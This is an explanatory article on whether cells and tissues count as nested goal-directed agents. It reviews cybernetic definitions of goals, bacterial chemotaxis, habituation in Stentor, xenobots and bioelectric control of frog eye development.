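# Multiscale agency in biology: cells and tissues as nested goal-directed agents

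## What does it mean to call a cell or a tissue an agent?

The axolotl, a salamander, can regrow a severed limb from a cone of dividing cells, the blastema, that forms at the wound. Only the missing tissue grows back, according to *Retinoic Acid Receptors and the Control of Positional Information*, so a cut at the wrist produces a hand and a cut at the elbow produces a forearm and hand. The new limb is at first far too small. Wells, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Neural control of growth and size in the axolotl limb regenerate*, followed animals ten centimetres long. Once the fingers had formed, the limb lengthened by about 0.04 centimetres a day for about four weeks, then at about half that rate until, by day 140, it matched the uninjured limbs of animals the same size. After that, it grew only as fast as the rest of the body.

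Some biologists describe this as a group of cells pursuing a goal, the complete limb. They see the whole animal as agents inside agents, in which cells pursue their own goals, the tissues they form pursue others, and so on up to the animal itself. The best-known advocate of this view is Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, whose *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) describes living agents as "made of parts that are themselves agents in important ways". McMillen and Levin (2024), in *Collective intelligence*, add that each level solves its own kind of problem, whether in the body's chemistry, its shape or its movements. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) goes further and calls cells autonomous agents.

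Developmental biologists, neuroscientists and philosophers of biology all study agency in cells and tissues, and much of the experimental work comes from Levin's laboratory and its collaborators. The subject now raises questions about moral status, meaning which things matter morally for their own sake. Many ethicists ground moral status in experiences or interests, and a body part with its own goals can look as if it might have both.

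### Cells, tissues and voltage

A cell is the smallest living part of a body. It consists of watery fluid and molecular machinery inside a thin, oily membrane. A tissue, such as muscle, is a sheet or mass of cells that do a common job. An organ, such as the heart, combines several tissues.

Much of the evidence about the goals of tissues concerns electricity. The fluids inside and outside a cell contain ions, which are electrically charged atoms or molecules such as sodium and potassium ions. Ions hardly cross the cell's oily membrane except through proteins. Some of these proteins, called ion channels, form pores, many of which open or close in response to a chemical or a voltage. Others pump ions from one side to the other. Pumps and channels keep the charge unequal on the two sides, and the resulting voltage difference across the membrane is called the membrane potential. In a resting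 nerve cell, the inside is about 70 millivolts (thousandths of a volt) negative relative to the outside. Nerve cells are known for fast changes in this voltage, but skin cells and embryonic cells also have a membrane potential.

Gap junctions are channels that let ions and small molecules pass directly between neighbouring cells. A voltage change in one cell can therefore spread to the next, and a patch of tissue can share an electrical signal without nerves. In Levin's framework, this signalling is an important part of what binds cells into larger agents.

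### Goals as the correction of error

Saying that a cell has goals requires a definition of "goal" that does not presuppose a mind. The usual definition comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals that took shape in the 1940s. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), one of the field's founding papers, grew out of Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would forecast the position of an enemy aircraft (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*). It proposed that behaviour has a purpose in the strict sense when the gap between a system's present state and some final state controls what the system does.

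Under a definition from 1943, a torpedo that seeks its target is goal-directed because signals from the target correct its course. A clock is not goal-directed, even though it was designed for a purpose and runs in good order, because its movement does not tend toward a final condition. A snake's strike at a frog does not qualify either, because it is over before any signal from the frog could alter it. An amoeba, which is a single cell, does qualify when it follows a stimulus, although it does not aim ahead of a moving target as a cat does when chasing a mouse.

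A home heating system with a thermostat is a simple example of a control loop. It has all five components that *A physiologist's view of homeostasis* (Modell, Cliff and colleagues, 2015) lists. A sensor measures the temperature of the room. A dial holds the setpoint, the value that the system acts to restore, say 20 degrees. An error detector compares the two. If someone opens a window and the room cools to 17 degrees, the error is three degrees. A controller converts the error into a command, and an effector, here the boiler, carries it out. As the room warms, the sensor keeps measuring and the error shrinks, until the boiler shuts off at 20 degrees. Engineers call this negative feedback because the response opposes the deviation.

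Bodies do something similar with temperature, blood sugar and much else. The physiologist Walter Cannon named it homeostasis, and Billman (2020), in *Homeostasis*, points out that Cannon deliberately took the Greek word for "similar" and avoided the one for "same", since the variable may move within a range. Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, quote a rule for body temperature that the physiologist Harold Hammel proposed in 1965:

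$$R - R_0 = \alpha_R\,(T_h - T_{set})$$

$R$ is the body's metabolic rate and $R_0$ is its basal level. $T_h$ is the measured temperature, $T_{set}$ is the setpoint, and $\alpha_R$ determines how strongly the body responds to each degree of error. For heat production $\alpha_R$ must be negative, since a cold body needs more heat. The response is proportional to the error, whereas the boiler is either on or off. The setpoint can also move, as it does in a fever, when it rises and makes a person shiver at a temperature that would normally already be too high.

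The philosopher Ernest Nagel drew from this tradition two tests that an observer can apply without examining the system's internal workings. Behaviour is *persistent* if the system adjusts to disturbances and still reaches its goal. It is *plastic* if the system can reach the goal from different starting points or by different routes. Nagel's example was the water in blood, which in mammals stays near 90 per cent. After the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys adjust how fast they remove water and the muscles adjust how fast they release it. The thermostat passes both tests. The axolotl's limb passes them more impressively, since it regrows the same anatomy from starting points as different as a cut at the wrist and a cut at the shoulder.

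A marble in a bowl also passes this test, even though it has no goal. It rolls back when pushed, and it settles at the bottom wherever on the side it is released. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the variables governing the system be independent of one another. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the philosopher Bedau uses a series of unusual pendulums as counterexamples to this condition and several stronger ones. One pendulum has a steel bob that swings above a magnet, so two independent forces return it to rest, but it has no goal either.

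An obvious way to exclude the marble is to look inside the system after all, and require a sensor and a comparison with a setpoint. But this may also exclude the regulation of body temperature, one of the textbook examples of a biological goal. A thermostat has a physical component that embodies the setpoint. Bechtel and Bich report that physiologists have looked for such a component in the body, and that some have given up on it. One of them, Andrej Romanovsky, thinks that body temperature rests at a balance point among several loops that work independently. If he is right, body temperature regulation qualifies only if we relax the requirement for a comparison with a setpoint, and then the marble qualifies too.

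The regenerating axolotl limb raises the same difficulty. Wells and colleagues argue against a fixed setpoint for its size, because axolotls grow throughout life and the right length on day 140 is no longer the length on the day of the cut. A fixed proportion of limb to body could still be the target. Wells and colleagues speculate that nerves supply a growth signal that becomes diluted as the limb grows. Growth would then slow without any comparison of actual and intended length, although their experiments also indicate that nerves alone do not determine the limb's final size.

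Researchers have found that limb cells hold memories of position that help determine the limb's pattern, as opposed to its size. Otsuki, Plattner and colleagues (2025), in *Molecular basis of positional memory in limb regeneration*, showed that cells on the posterior side of the limb retain a protein called Hand2 from embryonic development, which primes them to send out a key signal, Shh, after an amputation. Cherubino and McCusker (2026), in *The cellular logic of limb regeneration*, acknowledge that it is still unknown how the cells then rebuild only what is missing and not a whole second limb. The limb behaves as if it had a target, but nobody has yet shown where in the tissue that target is, or whether it has a particular location at all.

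In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher Okasha (2022) doubts for related reasons that goal-directed processes form a single natural kind. Knowing how a salamander regrows a limb doesn't help a biologist explain how a salmon finds its home stream. A separate dispute is whether such goals exist in nature or observers attribute them to it.

### Which sense of "agent"?

Samir Okasha has also distinguished four concepts of an agent, which ask for very different things.

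| Concept | What it requires | Example that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Internal source of action | The immediate cause of the behaviour lies inside the thing | A beating heart |
| Intelligent agent (computer science) | It senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response | A thermostat, a bacterium |
| Rational agent (economics) | Its choices are consistent, as if it were maximising some quantity | An animal with stable preferences among foods |
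| Intentional agent (philosophy of mind) | Beliefs, desires and intentions cause what it does | A person keeping an appointment |

The weakest concept of agency only separates doing something from undergoing it. A patient does something when she raises her arm, but not when a doctor lifts it for her. Many biological systems qualify as agents in this sense, though a species does not, since extinction is something that happens to it. The strongest concept, intentional agency, requires mental states such as beliefs, which excludes a bacterium that swims toward oxygen without believing that there is oxygen ahead.

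Most claims about cells and tissues use the computer scientist's concept of an agent, with a goal added. In this minimal sense, an agent is a system that acts to reach or keep certain states despite disturbance, and it need not be conscious. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* explicitly refers to goals "in the cybernetic sense". *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* borrows the psychologist William James's definition of intelligence as the ability to reach the same goal by different means, which is very close to Nagel's concept of plasticity.

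Cells, the immune system and thermostats all meet this low standard, so merely calling a cell an agent tells a biologist little. It is more informative to say how many kinds of disturbance a tissue can correct, how large they can be, and whether it can cope with one that its ancestors never encountered.

The vocabulary of agency can suggest more than the definition supports. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* argues that no sharp line divides systems that know from systems that only seem to, and therefore recommends dropping the quotation marks around words such as "knows". Even if so, a reader told that a tissue "knows" its shape and "wants" to restore it can easily credit the tissue with beliefs and desires that no experiment has tested for.

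### Four claims that need separate arguments

Writers on the subject often run together four claims about a body part:

1. **It is goal-directed.** It reaches or keeps certain states despite disturbance.
2. **It has cognition.** *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* uses this word for the processing between perception and action that lets a system draw on its past and anticipate its future, beyond reacting to the present moment.
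3. **It has experiences.** There is something that its condition feels like from the inside. If some of these experiences feel good or bad, the part is sentient.
4. **It has interests.** Things can go better or worse for the part itself.

None of these follows from another without further argument. A simple thermostat corrects errors but remembers nothing, so having a goal does not imply cognition. Clever-looking behaviour does not establish cognition either. Okasha gives the example of *Portia*, a hunting spider that detours around obstacles as if it had planned the route, losing sight of its prey on the way. Experiments showed that the spider instead follows a rule of thumb, steering by the horizontal lines in its field of vision.

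The step from cognition to experience is harder to test. Cognitive scientists regularly attribute representations to subsystems of a person without assuming that these representations are conscious, so evidence that a tissue stores and uses information does not settle whether the tissue feels anything. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* mostly confines itself to what systems can do, but it also holds that sentience is fundamentally a matter of goal-directed activity. This is a philosophical thesis that limb regeneration experiments cannot confirm.

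Evidence about the whole does not transfer to the parts either. Levin himself holds that a compound agent has memories and goals that belong to none of its parts alone, so evidence that an axolotl feels pain is not evidence that its liver does.

A system can pursue a goal without having interests, much as it can pursue one without cognition. The governor on a steam engine holds the speed steady, but the benefit goes to the people who use the engine. Something may also have interests without having experiences. Bedau maintains that water is good for a plant, although the plant has no attitudes and so cannot take an interest in water. He contrasts the plant with the whirlpool in a draining bath, which needs a steady inflow to survive but for which nothing is good or bad. Many ethicists would deny that either the plant or the whirlpool has interests, because they think that only a being that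 can feel has them. For these ethicists, the evidence that cells pursue goals bears on ethics only if it also gives some reason to think that cells feel.

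## What can single cells sense, learn and decide?

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long, swims toward food. Biologists have traced this behaviour, called chemotaxis, from the receptor at the cell's surface to the motor that drives its swimming. It is probably the best understood goal-directed behaviour of any cell.

### How a bacterium finds food

The bacterium swims by rotating several long filaments called flagella. As *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli* explains, flagella that turn counterclockwise form a bundle and push the cell forward in a movement called a run. Flagella that turn clockwise fly apart, and the cell tumbles before setting off in a new direction. A run lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of a second, according to *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*. The cell cannot steer, but it makes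 progress by delaying its next tumble while conditions improve.

The signal travels in three steps:

1. A food molecule, such as the amino acid aspartate, binds to a receptor in the cell's membrane.
2. The receptor changes shape, which makes an attached enzyme called CheA less active.
3. CheA normally adds phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which then drifts to the motors and makes them turn clockwise. With CheA less active, less CheY carries phosphate, and the run continues.

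With only these three steps, a cell in a rich patch would almost stop tumbling and swim straight out the other side. Two more enzymes, CheR and CheB, prevent this. *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* describes how CheR makes inactive receptors more active by attaching chemical tags called methyl groups, while CheB removes the tags from active receptors. Together they bring CheA back to a moderate level of activity even if the food is still there. Because they work slowly, the tags reflect the concentration a few seconds ago, while the food molecules on the receptor reflect the concentration now. This lag is the cell's short-term memory, as *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network* points out.

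Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, measured the lag by giving single, immobilised cells small steps up and down in aspartate. They describe how strongly CheA responds now to molecules that arrived a time $t$ ago with the function

$$K(t) = G\left(\frac{1}{\tau_1}e^{-t/\tau_1} - \frac{1}{\tau_2}e^{-t/\tau_2}\right)$$

where $G$ is the strength of the response. The first term averages over a very short time $\tau_1$, well below a second, and so represents the present. The second averages over a longer time $\tau_2$, about 7.4 seconds, and represents the recent past. The difference between them is the comparison that the cell needs. At a constant concentration the two averages are equal, and the response disappears.

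Larger cells can compare the concentrations at their two ends, but *E. coli* is too small for that. Endres (2026), in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, explains that random buffeting turns the cell around before it could measure a reliable difference along its length. It can therefore only compare concentrations over time.

Chemotaxis also shows clearly where the setpoint is, which the examples of body temperature and the axolotl limb left open. The bacterium holds the activity of CheA steady at the level where the effects of CheR and CheB balance, and no separate component stores this setpoint. The cell has no setpoint for food. It climbs toward food because it corrects its CheA activity a few seconds late. Even so, its behaviour passes Nagel's tests of persistence and plasticity, since a bacterium that has tumbled off course still makes its way up the gradient, from many starting points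 and by a different path each time.

A bacterium can climb a chemical gradient with very little information. Mattingly and colleagues estimate that in a gradient about a centimetre long, a typical cell obtains about 0.01 bits per second, or one yes-or-no answer every hundred seconds. In shallow gradients, this is at most about one per cent of what a perfect sensor could extract from the molecules reaching the cell's surface, because noise inside the cell obscures the rest. Yet in simulations that Endres describes, an ideal cell climbed only a few times faster. In *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026), Endres argues that running and tumbling cancels much of the noise through symmetry and averaging over time. Some biophysicists also suspect that noise is useful because it occasionally produces a very long run, which takes the cell to new patches of food.

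### Habituation in *Stentor*

A seven-second memory used for one fixed comparison is a very modest kind of learning. Stronger evidence comes from *Stentor coeruleus*, a trumpet-shaped pond cell about a millimetre long that anchors at one end and filters food at the other. When jolted, it contracts into a ball and stops feeding, so a cell that comes to ignore harmless jolts eats more. Psychologists call a declining response to a repeated stimulus habituation, and many regard it as the simplest form of learning. Fatigue from repeated contractions could produce the same decline, but in 1969 David Wood found that the decline in *Stentor* depends on how many taps the cell has received, not on how many times it has contracted.

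*A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* (2026) reports a much larger experiment. A device tapped dishes of cells from below 60 times, let them rest for one to five hours, and then tapped them another 60 times. The researchers scored 100 cells in each of 12 combinations of tapping rate and rest time. With one tap a minute, a typical cell's probability of contracting had fallen halfway after about 11 taps. After an hour's rest, the same drop took about a third fewer taps, which resembles habituation in animals, where it is also faster the second time.

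Incomplete recovery alone does not explain this. After an hour the cells were contracting at only about 70 per cent of their original rate, so they might have resumed where they left off. If so, the response would have fallen at the same rate in both series whenever it was equally strong. The researchers compared the rates at such moments and found that they differed. One of the paper's reviewers, who had long suspected incomplete recovery, accepted the result. It implies at least two memories in one cell, one that suppresses contraction and a second that changes how quickly the first one forms.

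The smooth decline is partly an artefact of averaging. Rajan and Makushok (2023) found that *Stentor* behaves like a two-state machine that switches at random, at rates that depend on the recent pattern of taps. Averaging many abrupt switches that happen at different times produces a smooth curve.

Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, investigated the chemistry behind this learning. More calcium in the water improved habituation. A drug that blocks CaMKII, an enzyme important for memory in animals, slowed and weakened it, although the drug also blocks some calcium channels. UCSF (2026), where the work was done, presented the findings as evidence that *Stentor* learns with machinery like that in human neurons. But drugs that stop a cell from making new proteins, which impair this kind of memory in animals, sped up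 habituation in *Stentor* and made it last longer, so *Stentor* apparently needs new proteins to forget. The memory could also survive cell division, which fits the researchers' proposal that it consists of inactivated receptors spread over the cell's surface, since each daughter would inherit some of them.

Habituation may not require complex machinery. Suppose each tap adds a little of a substance that makes contraction less likely and slowly disappears. Frequent taps would then suppress the response, and rest would restore it. In *Biochemically plausible models of habituation for single-cell learning*, Eckert and colleagues (2024) linked a few such processes in a computer model and reproduced many features of animal habituation. The model shows that a cell could habituate through simple chemistry, but it doesn't identify which chemistry *Stentor* uses.

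Bacteria also carry traces of their past over longer periods than chemotaxis requires. Georgia Tech's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain* (June 2026) describes an experiment that followed individual *E. coli* cells through shifts between rich and poor food. Cells that had been through rapid changes adapted better to new ones than cells from stable conditions did. "Learn" may be too generous a word, since the effect could be passive carryover. *Self-organization, Memory and Learning* (2025) points out that a dividing bacterium passes its proteins to its daughters, so a stress response can outlast the stress by many generations.

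### Does a cell ever choose?

A related species, *Stentor roeseli*, responds to an irritant in several ways. Early in the twentieth century, the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings squirted particles at it and reported a graded series of reactions. The cell bent away, then reversed the beating of its cilia (the tiny hairs that sweep in food), then contracted, and finally let go of its anchor and swam off. A 1967 attempt to repeat the experiment failed, but it used *Stentor coeruleus*, a species more likely to swim away.

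Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, returned to the correct species and used plastic beads as the irritant. Individual cells varied considerably, but they tended to bend or reverse their cilia before contracting, and to contract before detaching. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* describes this as sequential logic. Once a cell had begun contracting, its choice between contracting again and detaching resembled a fair coin toss.

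Whether a coin toss counts as a decision depends on how one defines an agent. In *Agency in the Evolutionary Transition to Multicellularity*, Newman, Benítez and colleagues require more than error correction. They distinguish merely functional behaviour, such as an amoeba dividing when it reaches a certain mass, from behaviour that is in some sense optional. For them, an agent can respond to the same situation in more than one way, and they consider the possibility that this is due to more than built-in randomness. *Stentor roeseli* clearly responds in more than one way, but the coin toss gives no sign of anything beyond randomness. The cell still meets the minimal definition of an agent, because it escalates its response until the irritation stops.

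### Learning that one thing follows another

In associative learning, an animal learns that one event goes with another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a signal meant food. This is harder to establish than habituation, because the experimenter must show that pairing the two events caused the change. A strong stimulus can temporarily make a cell respond more strongly to stimuli in general. This effect, called sensitisation, can be mistaken for association.

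Early claims that single cells could learn fared badly. *Learning in a simple biological system* describes how several studies reported that the pond cell *Tetrahymena* could learn to avoid light, and how another laboratory then failed to reproduce the result. In the 1950s the psychologist Beatrice Gelber repeatedly lowered a wire baited with bacteria into dishes of *Paramecium*, also a single-celled organism, and the cells afterwards gathered on a clean wire. Critics replied that bacteria left in the water had attracted them. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, think the field dismissed Gelber too quickly because the prevailing view was already that single cells could not learn by association. Gershman told The Scientist that the criticism stuck because it fitted people's predisposition. That is a good reason to repeat the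 experiments, but it does not strengthen the original results.

The largest body of data comes from amoebae. *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms* (2021) analysed the paths of more than 2,000 cells from three species. An amoeba in an electric field normally crawls toward the negative electrode. The experimenters applied the field while a chemical that attracts amoebae came from the positive side. Many cells later crawled toward the positive electrode when the field was on, even without the chemical. In *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus* (2026), Mueller, Martin and colleagues report that one of these species can also anticipate events that recur at regular intervals.

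Gershman's group has since tested *Stentor coeruleus* for associative learning, in an experiment described in Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*. Every 45 seconds, the cells received a weak tap, which alone made few of them contract, followed one second later by a strong tap. Over the first ten or so pairs, more cells contracted at the weak tap, but the response faded as the pairs continued. Habituation would produce the fading. The early rise could be association or sensitisation, and giving other cells the same taps unpaired would distinguish the two. If the rise depends on the pairing, a single cell can learn by association, which is described in textbooks as requiring a nervous system.

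### Spaced lessons for kidney cells

Single-celled pond organisms live alone, so natural selection may have equipped them to learn for themselves. To assess nested agency, we need to know whether cells from a body have similar abilities. Students remember more when they spread their study over several sessions than when they cram, and sea slugs show the same effect. Kukushkin, Carney and colleagues (2024) looked for it in human cells in a dish in *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells*.

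Researchers engineered two cell lines to make luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, whenever a protein called CREB switched on a particular stretch of DNA. CREB helps form long-term memories in animals. As training, they gave the cells pulses of two chemicals, forskolin and a phorbol ester, which set off signalling pathways that neurons also use. Some cells received four short pulses with gaps between them, and others received a single pulse as long as the four together. The spaced pulses produced more luciferase, and for longer. The single pulse also had a weaker effect on several other molecules involved in memory, according to *Humans, sea slugs, kidney cells*, an account of the work.

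This is solid evidence from real cells that the machinery responds to the timing of a signal as well as its total amount. Calling it memory stretches the word somewhat, because the researchers measured the glow of an added gene, and nothing the cells themselves did differed between the groups. Forskolin also acts inside the cell, bypassing the receptors that a natural signal would use. "Non-neural" describes the kidney line better than the other line, in which Kukushkin and Carew developed the reporter, because that line came from a neuroblastoma, a tumour of immature nerve tissue. The kidney cells matter most for the claim that this sensitivity to timing is widespread in the body, which is how Quanta Magazine (2025) presented it.

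### Learning in models of gene networks

A bolder claim, based on simulations, is that the gene regulatory networks in body cells can learn by association. A gene regulatory network is a set of genes that turn one another up or down through their products, and biologists often model it as equations with a variable for each gene's activity. Biswas, Manicka and colleagues (2021), in *Gene regulatory networks exhibit several kinds of memory*, tried to train published networks from many organisms as Pavlov trained dogs. In each network they looked for one variable that triggers a chosen response and another that does not. They activated the two together, then activated the second alone. In some networks, the second variable now triggered the response.

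The training had pushed the network from one stable pattern of activity to another, in which the same stimulus had a different effect. Many networks of this kind can settle into more than one such pattern. No connection in the network had changed, whereas learning in a brain is usually thought to strengthen or weaken connections between neurons.

Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025), in *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, measured how much the state of a whole network predicts about its future beyond what its parts predict separately. On average, this quantity more than doubled after training. Levin sees such results as a hint of how experience might bind parts into a more unified agent.

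Both studies come from Levin's laboratory, and both tested learning in mathematical models. A living cell has thousands of other genes, noise, and divisions that dilute its contents, any of which might wipe out the effect. *Engineering Basal Cognition* (2026) instead sets out the smallest gene circuits that should produce habituation, sensitisation and the advantage of spaced training. Building such small circuits in real cells would be a good way to test whether the behaviour survives there, because biologists know every part they put in.

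### What happens to a cell's abilities inside a body?

*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* describes the brain as a network of cells performing functions that many other cells, including bacteria, can also perform. On this view, a body is capable because its parts were already capable. The palaeobiologist Daniel McShea has evidence against this view. In *A complexity drain on cells in the evolution of multicellularity* (2002), he counted the kinds of parts inside cells, such as compartments and filaments. Free-living cells with nuclei had significantly more kinds of parts than the cells of animals and land plants.

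McShea had predicted this result. A cell that lives alone has to find food, move, defend itself and reproduce. Once a body takes over some of these tasks, the cell no longer needs the equipment for them, which takes energy and material to build. Natural selection should then favour cells that do without it. A human red blood cell is an extreme example, since it discards even its nucleus and spends its life carrying oxygen. If parts also lose abilities whenever other small agents merge into larger, more capable ones, the agents inside a complex animal may have rather limited abilities.

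However, counting a cell's kinds of parts does not directly measure its abilities. *E. coli* has far fewer kinds of parts than a skin cell and still finds its way to food. A body also divides work among its cells, so one cell type can lose an ability that another keeps or improves. For example, white blood cells hunt bacteria by chemotaxis throughout a person's life. McShea's finding is good evidence that the average cell in a body has fewer kinds of parts than a free-living one, but weaker evidence about how well it can solve problems.

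Taking cells out of the body is one way to find out what they can still do. Blackiston, Lederer and colleagues (2021), in *A cellular platform for the development of synthetic living machines*, removed cells that would have become skin from early embryos of the clawed frog *Xenopus*. Left alone in salt water, the cells stuck together in a ball about half a millimetre across, healed over, and grew cilia. Such cilia move mucus across a tadpole's skin, but here they propelled the ball, which was swimming within days. The researchers call these balls xenobots. They live for about ten days on the yolk stored in their cells, and can close most of a deep cut within minutes. They contain no nerve cells, and nobody altered their genes.

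Xenobots can produce more xenobots, in a limited sense. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) put xenobots in a dish with loose frog cells. The swimming xenobots pushed the cells into piles, and piles that were large enough grew cilia and began to swim too. With spherical parents, replication stopped after at most two rounds. No known animal or plant reproduces like this. But an object can push loose material into piles just by moving through it, and the experiment gives no reason to think that replication was a goal of the xenobots.

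Embryonic frog cells are unusually flexible, but adult human cells can also form new structures that move. Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Motile Living Biobots Self-Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells*, started with single cells from adult human airways. In a gel, each cell multiplied over two weeks into a small ball. When the researchers moved the balls into a thinner fluid, the cilia turned outward and the balls began to swim. These anthrobots measure 0.03 to 0.5 millimetres across, travel at 0.005 to 0.05 millimetres per second, and live for about 45 to 60 days. Some swim in tight loops and others in straight lines. When the researchers placed clusters of them on a scratch in a sheet of human nerve cells, the nerve cells grew back across the gap beneath them, for reasons that are still unclear.

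Both experiments show that cells keep abilities they never display in their normal place. A cell from the lining of an adult's windpipe can still build a closed, swimming body that no human ancestor ever had, so natural selection cannot have shaped that body directly. This limits what one can infer from McShea's count, because a cell may use equipment it keeps for one job to do a very different one.

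It is less clear how much of this is problem-solving. Newman and colleagues point out that in some early embryos, cells that differ in stickiness sort themselves out for purely physical reasons. Part of a xenobot's assembly may be like that. Its cilia beat as they normally would, but this has a new effect in their new position. An anthrobot's path correlates with its shape and the location of its cilia, as we would expect if its structure determined its path. A xenobot's quick healing is better evidence of a goal, because the tissue corrects a disturbance. Neither the 2021 paper on these swimming xenobots nor the anthrobot study shows them following a gradient up to food, which *E. coli* can do with a handful of proteins and a memory of seven seconds.

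## How do tissues build and restore a set anatomy?

The face of a *Xenopus* tadpole changes a great deal as the animal becomes a frog. In 2012 Laura Vandenberg and colleagues, in Levin's laboratory, deformed tadpoles' faces by suppressing a protein that pumps hydrogen ions across cell membranes. Some of the defects disappeared as the tadpoles grew. According to Levin's *Bioelectric networks*, the displaced organs take new paths, travel different distances, and form a normal frog face. If every organ instead moved a fixed distance in a fixed direction, a tadpole with misplaced eyes or nostrils would become an equally misshapen frog.

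Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles*, followed this up in another laboratory at Tufts. They deformed tadpoles' faces in four ways, using alcohol, two drugs and a molecule that hinders cartilage formation. They then compared the proportions of the eyes and the angles of the nostrils and mouth at an early and a later stage before metamorphosis. These measurements do not improve just because the head gets bigger.

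Tadpoles treated with the drug thioridazine recovered best. The share with severely malformed facial cartilage fell from more than 60 per cent to 13 per cent, and their nostrils went from more than 10 degrees out of line to less than 3. Among tadpoles given the molecule that hinders cartilage, the share with malformed cartilage fell from about 80 per cent to 43 per cent. With the other drug, ICI 118,551, at least 90 per cent had severely malformed or missing cartilage at every stage. The tadpoles could reshape existing cartilage but could not make pieces that had never formed.

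Some defects even get worse as the animal develops. In *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025) exposed embryos to the anti-parasite drug ivermectin. The animals' eyes were normally shaped at the early stage but abnormal later, and one of the lower-jaw cartilages became more cramped in every animal. Ivermectin opens certain chloride channels, so someone who thinks tissues store a target anatomy could argue that the drug altered the target as well as the face. Without a separate way to measure the target, the same argument could be used to explain away any failure to recover.

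Nobody yet knows how a tadpole's tissues detect that its face is misshapen. In the animals that recover, cells make more of two enzymes that break down the material between cells. This explains how cartilage can change shape, but not what determines the new shape. Jones and colleagues point out that neighbouring cartilages may push on one another as they grow. This pressure could even out a distorted face without any record of what a face should look like.

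### Oversized cells and barium

A newt's kidney tubule is a thin pipe with a wall of cells. In the 1940s the embryologist Gerhard Fankhauser studied newts with extra sets of chromosomes, which make cells larger. The tubules were still the normal size because fewer cells went into each one. *Bioelectric networks* recounts that when the cells were huge, a single cell would bend around on itself to enclose the channel. Levin takes this as evidence of top-down control, in which the anatomical goal determines which molecular mechanism is used to reach it, whether that is cooperation between several cells or the bending of one cell's internal skeleton.

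The experiment demonstrates Nagel's plasticity well, since the newt forms the same tubule in two different ways. It is weaker evidence that the tissue stores a plan of the tubule. Cells might join the wall until its tension, or the width of the channel, reaches a certain value. Fewer large cells would be needed to reach that value, and a single enormous cell might reach it by curling up. The tissue would still be correcting an error, but the setpoint would be a local quantity such as tension.

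Flatworms can cope with a disturbance that their ancestors are unlikely to have met. Barium blocks potassium channels, which most cells need to maintain their voltage. *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers placed 50 worms singly in a barium solution and 35 in plain water. Most of the worms in barium lost their heads. Some died, but others regenerated while still in the solution, and the researchers then measured which genes these worms were using.

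A worm that rebuilds its head in barium, after barium destroyed the old one, has solved a problem, at least in the minimal sense. But individual cells may be able to solve it on their own. If a cell whose voltage has drifted keeps changing its mix of channels and pumps until the voltage returns to normal, it could adapt to barium much as it would to any other disturbance of its voltage. The researchers analysed only fully regenerated worms, so the gene measurements provide little evidence of how many other responses the worms' cells tried first.

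### Eyes on the gut

Levin proposes that tissues store anatomical targets partly as bioelectric patterns. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* describes such patterns as scaffolds that hold "rough anatomical setpoints". It gives the example of the "electric face", a map of voltages that appears in a frog embryo and marks out regions of the future face.

The most detailed evidence comes from the eyes. In *Transmembrane voltage potential controls embryonic eye patterning in Xenopus laevis*, Pai, Aw and colleagues (2012) soaked frog embryos in a voltage-sensitive dye and saw two small clusters of cells, one on each side of the future face, that were more negative inside than the cells around them. Using electrodes, they measured a difference of about 10 millivolts. The clusters appeared before the activity of Pax6 and Rx1, two genes that direct eye formation, had split into left and right patches.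 Cells from the clusters later became part of the lens and retina.

To find out whether the voltage mattered, the researchers injected embryos with RNA for ion channels that make cells less negative. Two unrelated channels, which carry different ions, disrupted the eyes in 48 and 46 per cent of tadpoles. The same injections into cells that contribute little to the eyes had no significant effect. Adding chloride to the water weakens one channel's effect on voltage, and this reduced the share of malformed eyes from 48 to 21 per cent. These controls are strong because the two channels have little in common except their effect on voltage.

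The researchers then changed the voltage of cells throughout the embryo by injecting RNA for a faulty part of a potassium channel. About 20 per cent of the tadpoles grew patches of eye tissue in the wrong place, and 7.5 per cent grew a complete extra eye with a lens and a layered retina, in some cases on the gut. RNA for harmless marker proteins produced no extra eyes, and a second channel that pushes the voltage the other way reduced the share of tadpoles with extra eye tissue from 20 to 2 per cent. All the extra eye tissue came from injected cells, so the injections had turned those cells into eye cells rather than attracting cells that were already going to form an eye.

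In another set of embryos, extra eye tissue formed in 24 per cent of cases. When the researchers used drugs to block the calcium channels that open in response to voltage, this dropped to under 5 per cent. Blocking gap junctions instead made little difference, at 28 per cent. The voltage apparently acted by letting calcium into the cells that had received the RNA, without having to spread through the tissue.

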